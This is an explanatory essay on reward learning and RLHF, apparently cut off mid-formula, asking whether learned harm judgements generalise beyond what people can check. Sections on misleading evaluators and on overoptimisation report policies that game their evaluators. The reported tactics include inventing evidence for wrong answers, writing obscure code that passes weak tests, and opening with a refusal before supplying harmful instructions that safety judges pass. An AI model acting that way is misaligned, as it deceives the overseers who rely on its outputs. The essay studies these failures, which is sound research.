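# Can reward learning extend human concepts such as harm to situations people cannot understand?

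## What is reward learning, and which situations can people judge?

Reward learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on human judgement. A computer can check whether a system has won a game of Go, but many goals have no such test. No simple program can score whether an answer is helpful, a car drives well or an action harms somebody. For such goals, developers ask people which of a system's outputs are better, fit a function to those judgements, and train the system to score well on that function. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) call this technique reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

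Harm is a hard case for reward learning. People can easily recognise many harms, and a reward function fitted to their judgements may well identify them too. But a system useful in medicine or engineering will sometimes propose things whose effects its users do not understand. The learned function will score those proposals too, and it is far from clear how reliable those scores are.

### Reward functions, policies and reward models

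A reward function assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is. A policy is the rule a system uses to act. It takes in what the system has observed so far and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. In a language model, the policy takes a prompt and returns a probability for every possible reply. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that its actions collect more reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A system can succeed at one and fail at the other, for example by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

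Games supply their own reward function. For most other tasks somebody has to provide one, and functions written by hand tend to leave things out. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a very capable machine that has to find a process for clearing cancerous cells from a human body without harming the patient. That goal doesn't forbid stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments, and programmers can only add the prohibitions they think of. Soares considers training the machine on examples instead. Nobody can write down a formal criterion for "there is a cat in this video", but programmers can train a cat recogniser on labelled pictures, and perhaps they can train a recogniser of good and bad outcomes in the same way. Leike and colleagues rely on much the same comparison and say that it is an assumption. The comparison is weaker for harm, because harm can be harder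 to judge than whether a picture shows a cat, which anybody can check at a glance.

The reward model is the trained network that stands in for the reward function. Developers could in principle ask a person for every score, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes human ratings as costly, slow and inconsistent. With a reward model, people need to judge only a sample of cases, and the model scores the rest.

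### Learning from comparisons, step by step

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari video games. Their program cuts the policy's behaviour into clips one or two seconds long. A person watches two clips and marks one as better, marks them as equally good, or says they can't be compared. The program then trains the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far, and trains the policy to earn more of the predicted reward. The process repeats with clips of the new behaviour. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

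Turning "this one is better" into numbers takes a formula that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives output A the score r_A and output B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 88% if A's reward is 2 higher, and to about 98% if it is 4 higher. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

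Fitting the model means choosing scores that make thousands of recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose A's score is currently 2 higher than B's. If the person chose A, the penalty is about 0.13. If the person chose B, it is about 2.13, and the fitting procedure pushes the two scores closer together.

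Reward learning takes surprisingly little human effort. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games used 5,500 comparisons each and gave more mixed results. In the best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. People could recognise a good backflip even though nobody had a good way to write a reward function for one.

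Language models go through the same steps, with pairs of written replies in place of clips and a penalty for changing the policy. In the standard form, described in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), training maximises the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. The best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. So if one reply scores 2 more than another, its odds against the other rise about 7-fold when β is 1 and about 55-fold when β is 0.5. A low β makes the policy strongly favour replies with slightly higher scores, which can lead to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while what it is meant to measure gets worse.

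The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. As Zeng and colleagues note, the data do not determine a unique reward function unless something fixes the score of a reference action. This matters for a concept like harm because a comparison between two harmful outputs still ranks one above the other. The comparisons alone do not set a score below which an output is unacceptable, so developers who want such a threshold have to set it by other means.

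The formula also assumes that human mistakes are random and become rarer as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues found this too generous, so they also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 88% in the example to about 84% and limits the probability to 95%, however wide the gap. The correction accounts for slips of attention but not for a mistake that most people share, because a shared mistake looks the same in the data as a preference. The fitted function may then be a label predictor, which predicts what a person would say, including their errors.

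A single set of scores cannot always represent a group's preferences. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people rank three answers from best to worst. One ranks them 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 1, 2, 3. Each person is consistent, but two out of three prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two out of three prefer 2 to 3, and two out of three prefer 3 to 1. No assignment of one score to each answer can match all three majority preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, describes the feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous.

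Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour instead of comparisons. An expert demonstrates a task, and the method finds a reward function under which the expert's actions would have been a good choice. This helps when a task is easier to demonstrate than to explain, but it requires someone who can do the task. In theory, the method could also infer what people would want if they could think faster and knew more. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that this would require an accurate model of human cognition to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. They also note that observation alone cannot confirm such a model, because nobody ever observes people's true preferences.

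For mathematics and programming, developers can now often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that compares an answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests. Zeng and colleagues describe this as fundamental to training reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. No such program exists for harm in general, so judging harm still requires people or a model trained on human judgements.

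### Three kinds of situation

Suppose a city's water company uses an AI system to propose additives that kill bacteria or protect the pipes. One proposed compound makes people violently ill within an hour. Another slowly damages the kidneys, but the damage shows up only after fifteen years. A third affects a part of human biology that nobody has discovered, in ways no existing test would detect.

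The acute poisoning is directly judgeable, meaning that a person can assess it correctly with ordinary time and information. The kidney damage is judgeable with help. No one can detect it by drinking a glass of the water, but epidemiologists can by following thousands of residents for long enough, and an AI system that searches the medical records might help them detect it sooner. The effect on unknown biology is unjudgeable, meaning that people cannot assess it correctly even with the time and help available to them.

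Christiano and colleagues draw a similar line in their 2018 paper, sorting tasks by whether an algorithm, a human, or neither can provide the training signal. Humans can provide it for image classification and driving well, while designing a transit system or setting economic policy is "beyond human scale". Leike and colleagues list reasons why people may be unable to judge an outcome by inspecting it directly. The outcome may be very technical, like machine code, very complex, like a corporate network, or unfamiliar, or its effects may come late, as with a new gene in an ecosystem. The water additives illustrate both lateness and unfamiliarity. Waiting lets people see late effects, but it may not help them judge unfamiliar ones.

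Situations in the middle category take a long time to judge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its owner cares about how satisfied a user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training relies on quick signals, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot can satisfy that signal by sweeping the dirt under a rug. The paper suggests combining a few slow judgements with many quick ones. With water, the ratio would be extreme. Christiano and colleagues needed about five hours of human labour for five thousand comparisons of video clips, whereas one proper comparison of two additives for kidney damage could take fifteen years.

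One reply is that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, and Leike and colleagues base their research programme on this assumption. In computer science, for example, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take an enormous search, but anyone can verify a proposed trip quickly. They admit that yes-or-no questions are an exception. Judging whether "yes" is the correct answer to "Is this additive safe over a lifetime?" takes as much knowledge as answering the question in the first place. They argue that asking for an explanation along with the answer should make checking easier, and it probably does where the explanation rests on biology that people know.

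These categories describe whether people judge correctly, not how sure they feel. Almost any rater would take five seconds to approve clear, tasteless water that contained the kidney-damaging compound. In the video-clip experiments, raters could decline to compare two clips, and the researchers left those pairs out of the training data. The training data therefore gets nothing from a rater who realizes she can't judge a hard case, and gets an error from one who doesn't realize it. The reward model will still give the additive a score, whether raters skipped such cases or misjudged them.

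Situations that people cannot judge are also hard to study. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) notes that tasks beyond human evaluation have no ground-truth labels. Researchers therefore cannot directly measure how often a reward model gets such cases right, and must instead use cases that somebody can judge but that the training process treats as though nobody could.

### Opaque workings and uncheckable outputs

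Not understanding how an AI system works is a different problem from not being able to tell whether its outputs are any good, though the two are easily confused. A system is opaque if its developers and users cannot explain how it reaches its outputs. We can infer very little from a system's opacity about whether people can check those outputs. For example, a large neural network might propose a disinfectant for reasons that no chemist can reconstruct, but a technician could still find out within hours whether the compound kills bacteria in a dish.

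Soares recounts a real case from 2002, in which an evolutionary algorithm had to produce an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. Nobody had foreseen that solution, but anyone with a meter could confirm the oscillation. The case also suggests why it matters whether people understand a solution, even when they can check its output. A meter reading in that laboratory would not have shown that the circuit depended on those machines, and the circuit presumably would have stopped working without them.

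People can also understand how a decision is made without being able to judge its outcome. If the water company replaced its AI system with a published rule to buy the cheapest compound that kills the bacteria and passes the standard toxicity tests, every resident could understand each step. But whether the chosen compound will harm anyone in thirty years would be as uncertain as before. Soares makes the general point that the highest-scoring solution to a simple written goal may be one that nobody imagined, which makes it hard for people to verify that achieving the goal would lead to a good outcome.

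Learned reward functions are usually opaque themselves, and *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) treats this as a key limitation of current practice. The opacity can be avoided. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for reward functions written as ordinary program code, based on expert demonstrations. They obtained accurate rewards on tasks that included operating Android devices. A programmer can inspect such code and find a mistake in it. This would help less with the additive that acts on undiscovered biology, because a reader of the code would not know which line was missing.

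### Three separate claims

The hope that reward learning can protect people from harm includes at least three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. The most modest claim is that reward learning is reliable in situations people can judge. For example, the reward model would give a low score to a compound that poisons people within an hour, and to similar compounds, even when optimization strongly pushes the policy to find exceptions. Experiments can test this claim directly.

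A stronger claim is that the learned concept extends further, so that the reward model also gives low scores to the compound that damages kidneys and the one that works through unknown biology. Epidemiologists could find out after fifteen years whether the score for the kidney-damaging compound was right. There is no point at which people could check the score for the other compound, so confidence in it would have to rest on an argument for why the reward model should be right there, backed by its record on increasingly hard cases that people eventually settled.

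The last claim, about timing, could fail even if the technical claims are true. A method that extends the concept of harm perfectly would not help a city that adopted an opaque system's additive ten years before the method was ready. Whether that happens depends on how quickly companies and governments hand over work they cannot assess, and on what they demand first. Timing could also matter less than people fear if water companies keep refusing additives that nobody can vouch for.

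## How well do learned reward functions capture harm where people can judge?

When people can tell which of several replies is harmful, current reward models usually can too. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 prompts related to harmful uses of a language model. Each prompt came with four replies, only one of them acceptable, and a reward model was correct if it gave that reply the highest score. The leading reward models were correct on 88% to 97% of the prompts, compared with 25% for random guessing. On items that tested which reply had followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter, the same models were correct only 35% to 66% of the time.

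The safety scores probably overstate how well the models judge harm. The researchers kept these items conservative where users may disagree about what a model should do, so the test leaves out many cases in which people would argue about harm. In each item, the acceptable reply declined the request and the other three complied, so a reward model that simply favoured refusals could score well without having learned much about harm.

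A reward model's accuracy also depends on the language model that developers build it from. Malik and colleagues found that the underlying model's strengths and weaknesses carry over to the reward model. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, found something similar in a small simulation. Agents repeatedly chose among described actions that people had rated for ethics, honesty, fairness and other values. Those that grouped similar actions roughly as people do chose fewer harmful actions while learning and did better on actions they had not seen before.

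### Safety judges and the errors they share

Many developers now train models on the verdicts of a safety judge, a model that estimates whether a reply to a prompt is harmful. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm without an explanation. The study compared Jev's verdicts with human labels on 1,609 replies, 267 of which people had marked as harmful. It counted a verdict as confident if Jev assigned a probability of at least 93% to either harmful or harmless, which left about 19% of replies for a second judge to check.

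Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful replies (11.2%) but never confidently flagged a harmless one. An updated version still missed 29. These one-sided errors matter for training because a policy gets more reward for harmful replies that the judge passes. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test on human-rights cases, found that Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-language model Fanar, acting as judges, also missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies, although ChatGPT did not.

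A second judge would catch these misses if it made its mistakes on different replies. Lee and colleagues tried Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two openly available classifiers that flag unsafe text. With the same share of replies set aside for checking, Llama Guard 3 missed 10.9% of the harmful replies and WildGuard missed 12.4%. Of the 30 harmful replies that Jev missed, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If their errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 and Jev would have had about 3 misses in common. Larger models did little better on a later and much smaller sample. Of 10 replies that a human audit marked as harmful and Jev had confidently passed, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one.

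Ten replies are too few to show how much the strongest judges miss, but there is more evidence from outside safety. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several kinds of judge grade 5,003 items, each pairing a piece of writing with one criterion. The writing included essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, all with human grades. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. They also repeated 86.5% of a second judge's most confident errors. Most of these criteria had nothing to do with harm, so the exact rates may not carry over to safety, but safety judges built from similar models and data are unlikely to be much more independent of one another.

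Developers can also require more confidence before they accept a verdict. Raising Jev's threshold from 93% to 99% cut confident misses to 1.9% of harmful replies, but it sent 63% of all replies to the second judge. This removes most of the savings from using a cheap judge, and the verdicts on those replies still depend on the second judge's accuracy.

### People disagree about what counts as harm

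Part of the measured error comes from the labels. In the human audit by Lee and colleagues, two annotators independently labelled 200 replies from the end of training, using the same written guidelines. Leaving out seven replies that one of them couldn't judge, they disagreed on 29 and agreed on about 85%. Nearly all the replies were harmless, and two people who answer "harmless" almost every time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

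With agreement this low, the error rate depends on how the annotators' judgments are combined. Jev confidently passed 60 of the audited replies that Qwen3Guard, another judge, had flagged as unsafe or controversial. A third of those 60 were harmful if one annotator's objection is enough, and none were if both had to object. On the final labels, which followed one designated annotator in most disputes, 13.3% were harmful. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges' shared blind spot lies on a boundary that people also find unclear. That may justify passing some of these replies, but hardly with such confidence, since a well-calibrated judge would return a probability somewhere in the middle when people split on a reply.

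Other studies report much better agreement. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a human annotator and a Claude model reached a kappa of 0.86 on whether replies gave operationally useful harmful content. The study used only one annotator and 185 replies, and it deliberately included many unsafe ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, reports 95% agreement when its researchers rechecked 90 labelling assignments. But its labellers had the easier task of marking whether the model had gone along with a harmful request, even if its instructions would fail in practice.

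Under that rule, a recipe for a bomb that could never explode counts as harmful. Lee and colleagues instead asked Jev whether a reply "meaningfully helps cause harm", and by that definition the recipe might well count as harmless. A reward model that fits one definition perfectly will look inaccurate when judged by the other, so the number of errors is hard to interpret without knowing what the labellers were told to look for.

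Disagreement also varies with the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six language models as judges on about 350 prompts. Some prompts concerned violence and crime, while others sought advice in regulated fields such as finance, or asked for automated decisions about people. The researchers translated each exchange into five other languages, which should not change whether the reply is safe. They measured consistency on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judges scored between 0.37 and 0.80 on the safety of replies about violence and crime, but only between 0.09 and 0.58 on the other group. (One judge gave every reply in the second group the same verdict, so no score was possible for it.)

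Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most replies in that second group unsafe, with the explanation that a language model should not give such advice at all. This looks more like a different standard for harm than a mistake, and the study had no human labels to show which judge was right. Collecting labels would help only if the labelers agreed, or if developers decided whose view should count.

### People see only part of what happened

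Annotators can also agree on what harm is but lack the facts to recognise it. The best measurements of this come from a study of correctness, where researchers had reliable answers for comparison. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 evaluators checked a model's answers to two-choice questions about long stories. They had three minutes and a text of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). They were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The model had not yet been trained by reinforcement learning to give answers that evaluators would approve.

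The same study gave computer science and engineering students ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they were wrong 31% of the time. In a pilot, the students had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, while the benchmark used about 34. People were able to judge all these questions, since without a time limit they had settled the story questions and designed the programming tests.

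Something similar probably happens with harm. A rater who sees only a prompt and a reply doesn't know who asked, what the person already knew, or what happened next. The same table of drug doses might be routine for a nurse and dangerous for somebody in crisis. Jev also works from only the prompt and reply, so it can only learn or reproduce judgements that ignore this context. A reward model trained on such labels learns to predict how hurried people with incomplete evidence would label a reply, unless its designers also model what those people believed when they answered.

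### A policy can learn to look right

Training adds another source of error because a policy can earn more reward by producing more of the wrong answers that evaluators approve. Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens under ordinary training. They trained small language models with reinforcement learning, using one reward model fitted to general human preferences and another fitted to evaluations of answers about stories. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the student evaluators checked it.

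Evaluators approved the models' work more often after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setting, but the work was barely more correct. The evaluators' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Their error rate on the story questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance, when the models were trained with the reward model made for those questions. The models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence for wrong answers, and to write partly incorrect programs that were harder to read and still passed the evaluators' own tests.

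For a while, researchers cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as a natural case of misleading behaviour, but its evidence now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found faults that they consider serious. In a longer write-up, they explain that training cut each story off after 482 tokens, so in most cases the model could not have found the answer, and that the reward model was not given the story at all. This left the model little to learn except how to make a guess sound convincing. When they repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

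Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could take in longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward. When they took the stories away again, accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the reasoning must explain part of the difference. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. About 30% of the programming problems were also missing part of their description, a less severe fault.

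Wen and colleagues reply that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time cannot check long texts either. This fairly describes many real supervisors, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the original paper's: training on the approval of judges who can't see the evidence can produce persuasive errors. The experiment gives little reason to expect this by default when the policy and the judge both have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues do accept the general danger, and say that optimising for feedback from users rather than paid annotators has already misled people in deployed products.

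Newer experiments show a cruder version of the same problem with automated judges. When Lee and colleagues used WildGuard as the reward, it missed more harmful replies by the end of training, according to one of their two reference judges, with a clear rise in one of two runs. Most of those replies opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) independently warns that safety classifiers may misjudge such replies. The evidence from the WildGuard experiment is tentative because the other reference judge showed no rise and no human checked the replies.

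### Overoptimisation

The simplest way to optimize for a learned reward is best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n replies and gives the user the one that the reward model scores highest. With a small n, this mostly selects better replies. As n grows, it also selects replies that the reward model overrates, because a high score can come from a reply's quality or from an error in the scoring.

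Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a separate "gold" reward model in place of the true judge, which let them score as many replies as they liked. Under best-of-n, the true reward followed

true reward = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, which measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of replies. The constant a is the rate at which the true reward first rises, and b determines how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the true reward is 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, then falls back to zero at d = 10, while the learned score keeps rising. In general, the peak is at d = a/(2b).

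Where the peak falls depends on the reward model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 16 replies gives a d of about 1.35, and choosing the best of 10,000 gives about 2.9. With the constants above, results would still be improving at 10,000 replies and would peak at about 200 billion. If b were 0.3, the peak would come at about 43 replies and be a third as high. These constants are only illustrative, and the formula describes best-of-n, not reinforcement learning.

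Later work suggests that the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on details that ordinary accuracy tests do not measure. Lee and colleagues trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for 300 steps, using Jev's probability as the reward on harmful prompts. They tracked harmful replies that Jev confidently passed, with Qwen3Guard as the reference for what was harmful. These replies became rarer in all 11 runs, and clearly so in seven. In one main run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of the replies to harmful prompts. This is a better result than the formula might suggest, although the trend could still reverse in a longer run.

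Training removed the harm that Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed. As a result, the share of remaining harmful replies that Jev confidently passed rose from 14% to 18% in that run, and from 12.5% to 32% in a second run with the same settings. Both trained models also became less helpful on ordinary requests, which the reward did not measure. They lost to the original model in a comparison of helpfulness until the researchers added a term for it to the reward.

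When the researchers made a small change to the reward, rounding Jev's probability to pass or fail, the harmful replies that Jev confidently passed rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in another. Yet on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 29% before training to about 16%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have concluded that training had gone well. The levels in all these runs call for some caution, because the human audit suggests that the reference judge overstates confident misses seven- to ninefold.

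Attackers who search for prompts that make a model produce harmful text run into the same problem. They often let a safety judge decide whether they have succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked such judgments against 6,642 human labels on replies from four models under five kinds of attack. One attack, a form of best-of-n, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps a reply that the judge calls harmful. On one model, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

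The four judges in that audit did little better than chance. One was right about 45% to 58% of replies to direct requests, depending on which model had produced them. When three judges were wrong about a reply, the fourth usually was too. These figures are not average accuracies, because the researchers labelled only replies that a different judge had already flagged, which filled the sample with hard cases. Many replies also came from attacks that distort the text in ways that were absent from the judges' training data. The audit therefore measures how judges perform on replies selected by a search, which is relevant to reward learning because a policy in training also conducts a search.

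Benchmark scores poorly predict how reward models perform under such a search. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's score on their test predicted its usefulness well when it only had to choose the best of 16 replies (a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models), but barely predicted it in reinforcement learning. There, reward models with quite different scores produced similar results, and some high scorers did badly because they came from a different model family than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the older RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. Those comparisons mostly concerned tasks such as mathematics and programming, so it is unclear how far the findings hold for harm.

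### How far "reliable" is earned

Learned reward functions seem to capture harm in ordinary replies that most people would call harmful. On a test built from clear cases, reward models choose the acceptable reply at least about 90% of the time. Judges are more consistent about violence than about financial advice. Training small models on a judge's probability made them safer in practice, even counting the harm the judge missed. In contested areas such as medical or financial advice, it isn't clear what an accurate score would be.

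Optimisation makes it much more likely that a harmful reply will get past Jev. Lee and colleagues found that Jev confidently missed 11.2% of harmful replies. If these misses were independent, a search that tried 16 harmful replies would have an 85% chance of finding at least one that passed. Real misses are not independent, so 16 variations on a theme Jev recognises might all fail. But a policy that found a kind of reply Jev overlooks, such as a refusal followed by the harmful instructions, could succeed almost every time. A 90% average doesn't show which of these will happen.

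Where people can judge harm, developers have a remedy: they can have people label the replies that training ends up favouring, as Lee and colleagues did with 200 replies. That audit was small and its annotators often disagreed, but it showed that the reference judge had greatly overcounted confident misses.

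## Why might agreement on judged cases fail to settle the others?

The labels people gave to other cases do not determine how a reward model will score a water additive that acts on undiscovered biology. Developers can't correct that score by collecting more labels, because nobody knows which label the additive should get.

### Many functions fit the same labels

Suppose people have correctly judged 1,000 additives as harmful or harmless, and 20 more are beyond anyone's ability to judge. There are 2^20 ways to label those 20, or just over a million, and each is consistent with all 1,000 judgments. Labelling another million additives that people can judge would not rule out any of them. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well, though they disagree about cases the evidence doesn't cover.

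Most of those functions are arbitrary, and no sensible learning method would select them. A learner can generalise only because it favours some functions over others before it sees any data, and engineers supply some of those preferences using knowledge they did not get from the training data. For example, many image recognisers train with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. This favours smooth boundaries between categories, which helps because the categories people care about tend to have them.

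A learner scoring the additives might plausibly choose any of at least three simple functions. The first tracks harm itself and would give low scores to the acute poison, the compound that damages kidneys and the compound that acts on unknown biology. The second tracks what a rater would say after looking at a glass of the water and hearing how people felt an hour later, and would give a low score only to the acute poison. The third tracks what epidemiologists would conclude after fifteen years, and would give low scores to the acute poison and the compound that damages kidneys, but not to the compound that acts on unknown biology. If the training data contain only acute poisons and harmless compounds, all three functions fit equally well.

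Better labels, collected fifteen years later, would rule out the function that predicts a rater's quick verdict. But they would not distinguish harm from what the epidemiologists would conclude, since those conclusions are the labels. However good the labels get, a function that predicts the best judgement people can make will agree with all of them.

### "This is harmful" and "a human would call this harmful"

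A label predictor is therefore harder to rule out than the million arbitrary functions. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post about AI systems that work around bans on particular behaviour, thought it was also the more likely outcome. The commenter argued that a system learning which ways of influencing people are legitimate will, by default, learn that something is legitimate if and only if a human would label it so, and that any other generalisation would require some special ingredient.

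Correcting the labels removes one reason to expect a model to learn what its labellers believe instead of what is true, but it does not make the model likely to learn the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* argues that if the people who label a model's answers make mistakes, training rewards the model for repeating what they believe. If they make none, it argues, "tell the truth" and "say what the questioner thinks is true" fit the labels equally well, and which one the model learns might as well be a coin flip.

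How strongly the judged cases favour one explanation of raters' answers over another depends on the mistakes raters make. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI safety, holds that these mistakes are regular and predictable, so the best explanation of the answers also predicts the mistakes.

### What twenty mistakes are worth

One way to compare hypotheses is by how briefly you can write down the data using each one. You add the length of the hypothesis, in bits, to the number of bits you need to reconstruct the labels once you have it, and choose the hypothesis with the smallest total. This is a formal version of Occam's razor, since a more complicated hypothesis is chosen only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds in length.

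Suppose people have labelled 1,000 cases and 2% of the labels are mistakes. One hypothesis treats the labels as harm plus random noise, so it gives each label a 98% chance of being right. With an efficient code, an event of probability p takes −log₂(p) bits to record. Each correct label takes 0.029 bits and each mistake takes 5.64, so the total is

980 × 0.029 + 20 × 5.64 ≈ 141 bits

A label predictor that predicts all 20 mistakes needs none of the 141 bits that the harm function needs to encode them. Its total is therefore smaller unless its description is over 141 bits longer than the harm function's. If it predicts only 10 of the mistakes and treats the rest as noise, it needs about 81 bits for the labels, so its description can be only about 60 bits longer before it loses this advantage.

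The advantage disappears if the mistakes are unpredictable. If raters sometimes press the wrong button by accident, for instance, even complete knowledge of their psychology won't help predict when. Encoding the labels then takes 141 bits under either hypothesis, so the label predictor's total is longer by the extra length of its own description. Random slips do little to move a learner away from the concept of harm, but many of the errors described earlier were far from random. Hurried evaluators approved wrong answers that came with plausible evidence, and several safety judges overlooked the same harmful replies.

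A budget of 141 bits would store about 18 characters of ordinary text, far too few to describe human psychology from scratch. But the budget grows with the number of labels. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, it is about 14,100 bits, while the description of the errors stays the same length if the kinds of error are the same. Collecting more labels of the same quality therefore helps the label predictor.

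Neural networks do not choose between hypotheses by adding up bits, as this calculation does, and a function that is short to write down may be hard for them to learn. The extra bits also don't have to describe a person. A learner could keep the concept of harm and add a patch such as "raters miss slow damage to organs". That patched function would wrongly pass the kidney compound, but it might still mark down something that is harmful in a way the patch doesn't cover. So predictable mistakes favour hypotheses that predict them, but we can't tell from them how those hypotheses will treat a new kind of case.

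### Inferring values from everything a person does

Labels are only one source of evidence about what people value. Perhaps a learner that saw everything a person would ever do could work out their goals and discount their mistakes. Paul Christiano and Jacob Cannell argued about this in the comments on *Concept Safety* (Kaj_Sotala, 2015), a post about giving AI systems concepts similar to ours. Cannell proposed fitting a large model of human behaviour to data, with one component representing the person's values, and then passing that component to a more capable system.

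Christiano answered with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table listing what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Cannell thought this was fairly easy and guessed that the problem could be stated in a few hundred lines of code. Christiano replied that nothing would make the fitting process put the person's values into the component labelled "values". He said the model would predict behaviour very well, but would divide that work among its components in whatever way was most efficient.

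Cannell then wrote out a simple version, and it bore this out. In the standard equation for a planning agent, the value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here p is the agent's model of how likely each next state s′ is, R is the reward, V is the value of continuing from there, and γ discounts the future. Cannell noticed that because the world model and the reward are multiplied together, either can encode what the other is meant to represent. Fitting could set the reward to 1 everywhere and encode everything else in the world model.

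Christiano described a subtler failure, in which the learned reward could be 1 whenever the last action matches what the person was predicted to do. This reward fits the person's behaviour better than any account that treats them as a perfect planner, because it reproduces their mistakes. A more capable system that maximised it would copy the person, including their mistakes.

Cannell's proposed fix was to limit the world model to roughly the complexity of the human cortex and to train it first on data in which nobody acts, which would make it harder for the reward to end up in the wrong place. He also proposed a test on Atari games, in which a system would infer the score from watching experts and then try to outplay them. Christiano agreed that it would probably beat simple imitation. But he thought that existing methods, given enough data, would copy the experts' most common moves unless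 a strong preference for simple rewards outweighed the data. Cannell eventually said that carrying the approach out fully seemed to require reverse engineering the brain.

In a separate essay on the same problem, Christiano explains why prediction is the wrong standard. A perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate that person perfectly. Doing better than the person requires a model of their mistakes, so he calls that model "the main affair". In narrow tasks such as driving, people act almost rationally and a simple model of their mistakes is enough. He doubts that a simple model would work for designing a city or setting policy.

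### Why simplicity does not separate values from errors

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed in 2018 that this does not work. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Together these produce the person's behaviour, or policy:

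p(R) = policy

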